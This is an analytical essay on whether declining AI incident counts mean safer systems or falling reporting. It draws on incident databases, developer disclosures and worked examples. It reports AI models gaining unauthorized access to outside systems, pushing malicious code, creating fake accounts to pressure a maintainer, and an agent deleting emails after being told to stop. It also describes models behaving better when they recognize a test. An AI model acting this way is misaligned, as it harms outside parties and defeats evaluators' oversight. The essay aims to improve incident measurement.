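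Even that small fall is weak evidence about safety, because the figures include attempts at misuse that OpenAI stopped, and they grow when the company spends more on detection.

### What the news databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to collect news stories in many languages, recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

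The AI Incident Database has kept growing in 2026. Its editors added 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 108 from November to January (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Judging by the entry numbers, they added another 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July.

However, at least 15 of those 148 entries concern manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports about an election there prompted a search through older local coverage. Another entry concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. The count can therefore rise or fall with the time editors have available. The database also depends on a small group of volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions.

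The OECD's software can count one event several times. It groups only articles that appear within four days of each other, so a death can be counted again when the family sues a year later. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

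Changes in news coverage could also make a count fall. The first lawyer to file a brief with citations invented by a chatbot was news around the world, but later cases may not be reported at all. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news. That share may have fallen because AI has become safer relative to how much people use it, or because journalists have more AI stories to write about, such as stock-market listings and elections.

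Trout and colleagues tried to adjust for the growth in AI use. They combined the AI Incident Database with lawsuits and companies' moderation figures, and compared the result with several measures of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew about 3.8-fold and use about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

The true rate could have stayed the same only if the reporting probability also fell by 80%, for example from 50% to 10%. A drop that large would be extraordinary in an injury log, but it is easier to imagine in a news database. If journalists have room for 10 stories a week about AI failures, and failures become five times as common, the share they cover falls by 80% without anyone hiding anything.

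Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing, and that this outweighs the extra attention AI now gets. When they left that database out, the rate still fell by about 69%. They call their conclusion directional rather than definitive, which seems right because it rests on three years of data and mixes such different records.

### Reports halve while use doubles

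Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents one year and 20 the next, while use of its models doubles. The developer announces that incidents have halved and that incidents per use have fallen by 75%.

Suppose also that the developer reported 60% of its incidents in the first year and 30% in the second. Dividing by the reporting probability, as with the injury rates earlier, gives the number that actually happened:

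40 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 67

20 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 67

The number of incidents did not change, so the whole decline in the count is a reporting artifact. But the models did become safer in one sense, because use doubled while incidents stayed at about 67, which halved the rate per use. The table shows how the answer changes with the second year's reporting probability.

| Share reported in the second year | Actual incidents in the second year | Change in incidents per use |
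|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33 | Down 75% |
| 30% | 67 | Down 50% |
| 15% | 133 | No change |
| 10% | 200 | Up 50% |

All four rows fit the developer's figures equally well. A customer deciding whether to buy the model would care most about incidents per use. A regulator might care more about the total, since doubling the incidents doubles the number of people hurt, no matter how much use has grown.

"Use" is also harder to define than hours worked. A developer can count its users, their messages, the money they spend or the text its models process. In Trout and colleagues' calculation, use grew between 15-fold and 34-fold, depending on which measure they left out. A developer that wanted a flattering rate could choose the fastest-growing measure. If the text processed in the example had grown tenfold while the number of users only doubled, dividing by text would make even the 200 incidents in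 the last row look like a 70% improvement.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a real case in which the count rose while the rate fell. They estimate that people in the United States sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of about two-thirds, but the share of conversations with bad responses fell from 60% to 33%.

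These numbers are rough because they depend on OpenAI's own figures for how many of its users have such conversations and how well its models respond, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to other companies' chatbots. After allowing for errors, they estimated a 59% chance that use grew while the rate fell and a 10% chance that both grew. In the rest of their simulations, at least one trend was too flat to classify.

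### Are developers like employers?

Underreporting, the workplace explanation for a falling count, can explain a fall in AI incidents only if developers have a reason to leave incidents out, some freedom to decide what counts as one, and little fear that outsiders will correct them. They must also report a smaller share of their incidents than they used to.

Developers have a reason not to report incidents, as the previous section described, and so do businesses that use AI. A bank whose AI agent sends payments to the wrong customers may not want to tell the public, or even the developer. Trout and colleagues think that reputational concerns discourage businesses from disclosing such failures, and that nobody knows how often the failures happen.

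Developers also have some freedom over definitions. Under California's law, for example, a developer must judge whether a model's deception shows a "materially" greater catastrophic risk. Even a good-faith decision can greatly change a count. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable and removed the links in bulk. These removals made up more than 80% of the actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues reasonably excluded them as an anomaly. Including them would have made the 2024 count of such actions more than five times as high and could have erased much of the rise to 2025.

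Outsiders have little ability to check incidents that happen inside a company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they cannot analyze an incident or hold the developer accountable if the records never leave the company. Disclosures to investors do not solve this problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, but the sample excluded OpenAI because it was a private company. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

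Evidence for the last condition, a falling probability that incidents are reported, is missing. The closest available evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Stanford HAI reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in disclosure about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. Companies that disclose less about their models may also disclose less about their failures, but the index cannot show this because it does not count incidents.

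California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the prospect of selling stock could lower the share of incidents reported by making developers more cautious about disclosing them, while New York's reporting law and developers' better searches of their own records could raise it. Unless that share is falling, the other three conditions can explain why a count is too low but not why it falls.

### Where the comparison breaks down

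An AI developer that keeps transcripts of what its models did can find an incident long after it happened, whereas a worker's cut hand leaves little trace after a month. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a fourth incident, from January, turned up in August while staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator.

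Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged, and the search found no further incidents of similar severity. The company's published count had risen from three to four because it had looked harder, although nothing new had gone wrong. A less thorough search the following year could have lowered the count even if just as many incidents had occurred. The episode also suggests that outside checks help even when the outsider does not find the problem, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing records for METR.

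Members of the public can expose some AI failures themselves. When xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, users spread screenshots within hours. They risked very little, unlike an injured worker who might lose a job for publicizing an accident.

Many users still don't report incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looked for posts on X about AI systems that appeared to deceive or disobey people, notes that confidentiality may prevent professional programmers from sharing transcripts, and that less technical users may not recognize such behavior. Its estimates are almost certainly too low, and only the developers' internal monitoring data could show by how much. Users also cannot post about an agent that escapes during a private test.

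AI products change much faster than factories. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 includes a court filing with quotations that Claude had reportedly made up, and an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails after she told it to stop. If customers switch from chatbots to agents, a developer could record fewer invented quotations and more deleted emails. Its total number of incidents might fall even as the average incident became more serious. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are already getting more severe. They compare a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025, though this comparison relies partly on allegations that courts have not yet decided.

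The biggest gap in AI incident data is that it has no equivalent of the workplace death count, which researchers can use to check the trend in minor injuries. A death certificate may record a suicide, but it will not usually mention the person's conversations with a chatbot. Slow harms are even harder to count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. Back pain that worsens over a year is hard to count for the same reason.

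Self-driving cars are an exception because companies have to report crashes to the federal government, police attend many of the serious ones, and distance driven is a sensible measure of use. If reports of scraped bumpers halved while injuries per mile stayed the same, a regulator would have reason to suspect underreporting. No one can yet make that comparison for chatbots and agents.

### When a model says it is in a test

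Test results can also improve without models behaving more safely. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

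Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. Anthropic notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then, and that the safeguards used on Anthropic's publicly released models were switched off for the test. Those conditions help explain how the model could reach real people, but they do not excuse what it did.

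UK AISI later replayed the scenario in a simulation. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. The models may have become safer, or they may behave better when they recognize a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from awareness of the test.

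Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the runs it takes to be real and never attacks in runs it identifies as tests. If an older version identifies 10% of test runs as tests, testers will see attacks in 18% of all runs. If a newer version identifies 70%, they will see attacks in only 6%. The measured attack rate would fall by two-thirds, although both versions would be equally dangerous outside a test.

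Awareness of a test does not always make a model behave better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, and attacked them anyway. A model that attacks because it thinks nobody real will suffer could look more dangerous in tests than it is in ordinary use. Test awareness can therefore bias results in either direction, and the newer models' statements about tests do not prove that their improvement is false.

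Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators could also compare the attack rates of older and newer models in only the runs where the model does not mention a test. If the newer models attack less often in those runs too, better training becomes a more likely explanation, though a model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

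The case resembles underreporting only in that a measured rate can fall because the conditions of measurement changed. None of this is evidence that a company hid incidents. AISI published the results, and Anthropic published its own analysis the same day.

### What would separate the explanations

To make a falling count credible, a developer could start by keeping its definitions fixed. If it had to change them, it could apply both versions to the same year's transcripts and publish both totals. A developer with stored transcripts would only need to search them again, unlike US employers when the rules for recording injuries changed in 2002.

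It could also publish usage figures for each product, so that a move from chatbots to agents would not look like an improvement in safety. For agents, hours spent working might be the closest equivalent to the hours in an injury rate, though comparisons between models would need care because a faster model does more in an hour.

Auditors would have to check what the developer's search had missed. In Anthropic's wider search, software excluded about 98% of the transcripts, some 472 million, before Claude reviewed the rest. If an auditor read 3,000 of the excluded transcripts at random and found no incidents, the true rate among them could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 472,000 missed incidents. A random sample is therefore almost useless for measuring rare events. Auditors could learn more by planting 100 staged incidents among the transcripts and counting how many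 the search found. If it found 90 one year and 60 the next, a falling count would be expected even if incidents had not become rarer.

Severity classes would also help by letting outsiders compare trends in minor and serious incidents, as researchers do with injuries. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to grade the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database. The system could give outsiders a common scale, but it can grade only reported incidents.

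The most useful evidence would be a second list of incidents that the developer did not control. It could draw on users, organizations that AI agents had attacked, and insurers. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share a database of incidents, which could work well because businesses must report a loss to claim for it. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a stake in the proposal. Surveys could also help. In a survey of business leaders reported by Stanford HAI, the share of organizations with AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among organizations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

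With two lists of incidents, researchers could use capture-recapture, which estimates the total from the overlap between them. In the earlier example, the developer reported 40 incidents in the first year. Suppose outsiders independently recorded 30, and 18 of these were also on the developer's list. The developer then reported 60% of the outsiders' incidents, and if its 40 reports were also 60% of all incidents, the total was about 67. In the second year, the developer reported 20 incidents and suppose outsiders again recorded 30, but only 9 appeared on both lists. The developer's share fell to 30%, and the estimated total was still about 67.

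The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful, because a dramatic failure will probably appear on both lists, while an incident in which an agent quietly reads the wrong files may appear on neither. Researchers would then overestimate the share of incidents that the developer reports. They could still detect a large fall in that share, as long as outsiders kept finding the same kinds of incident each year.
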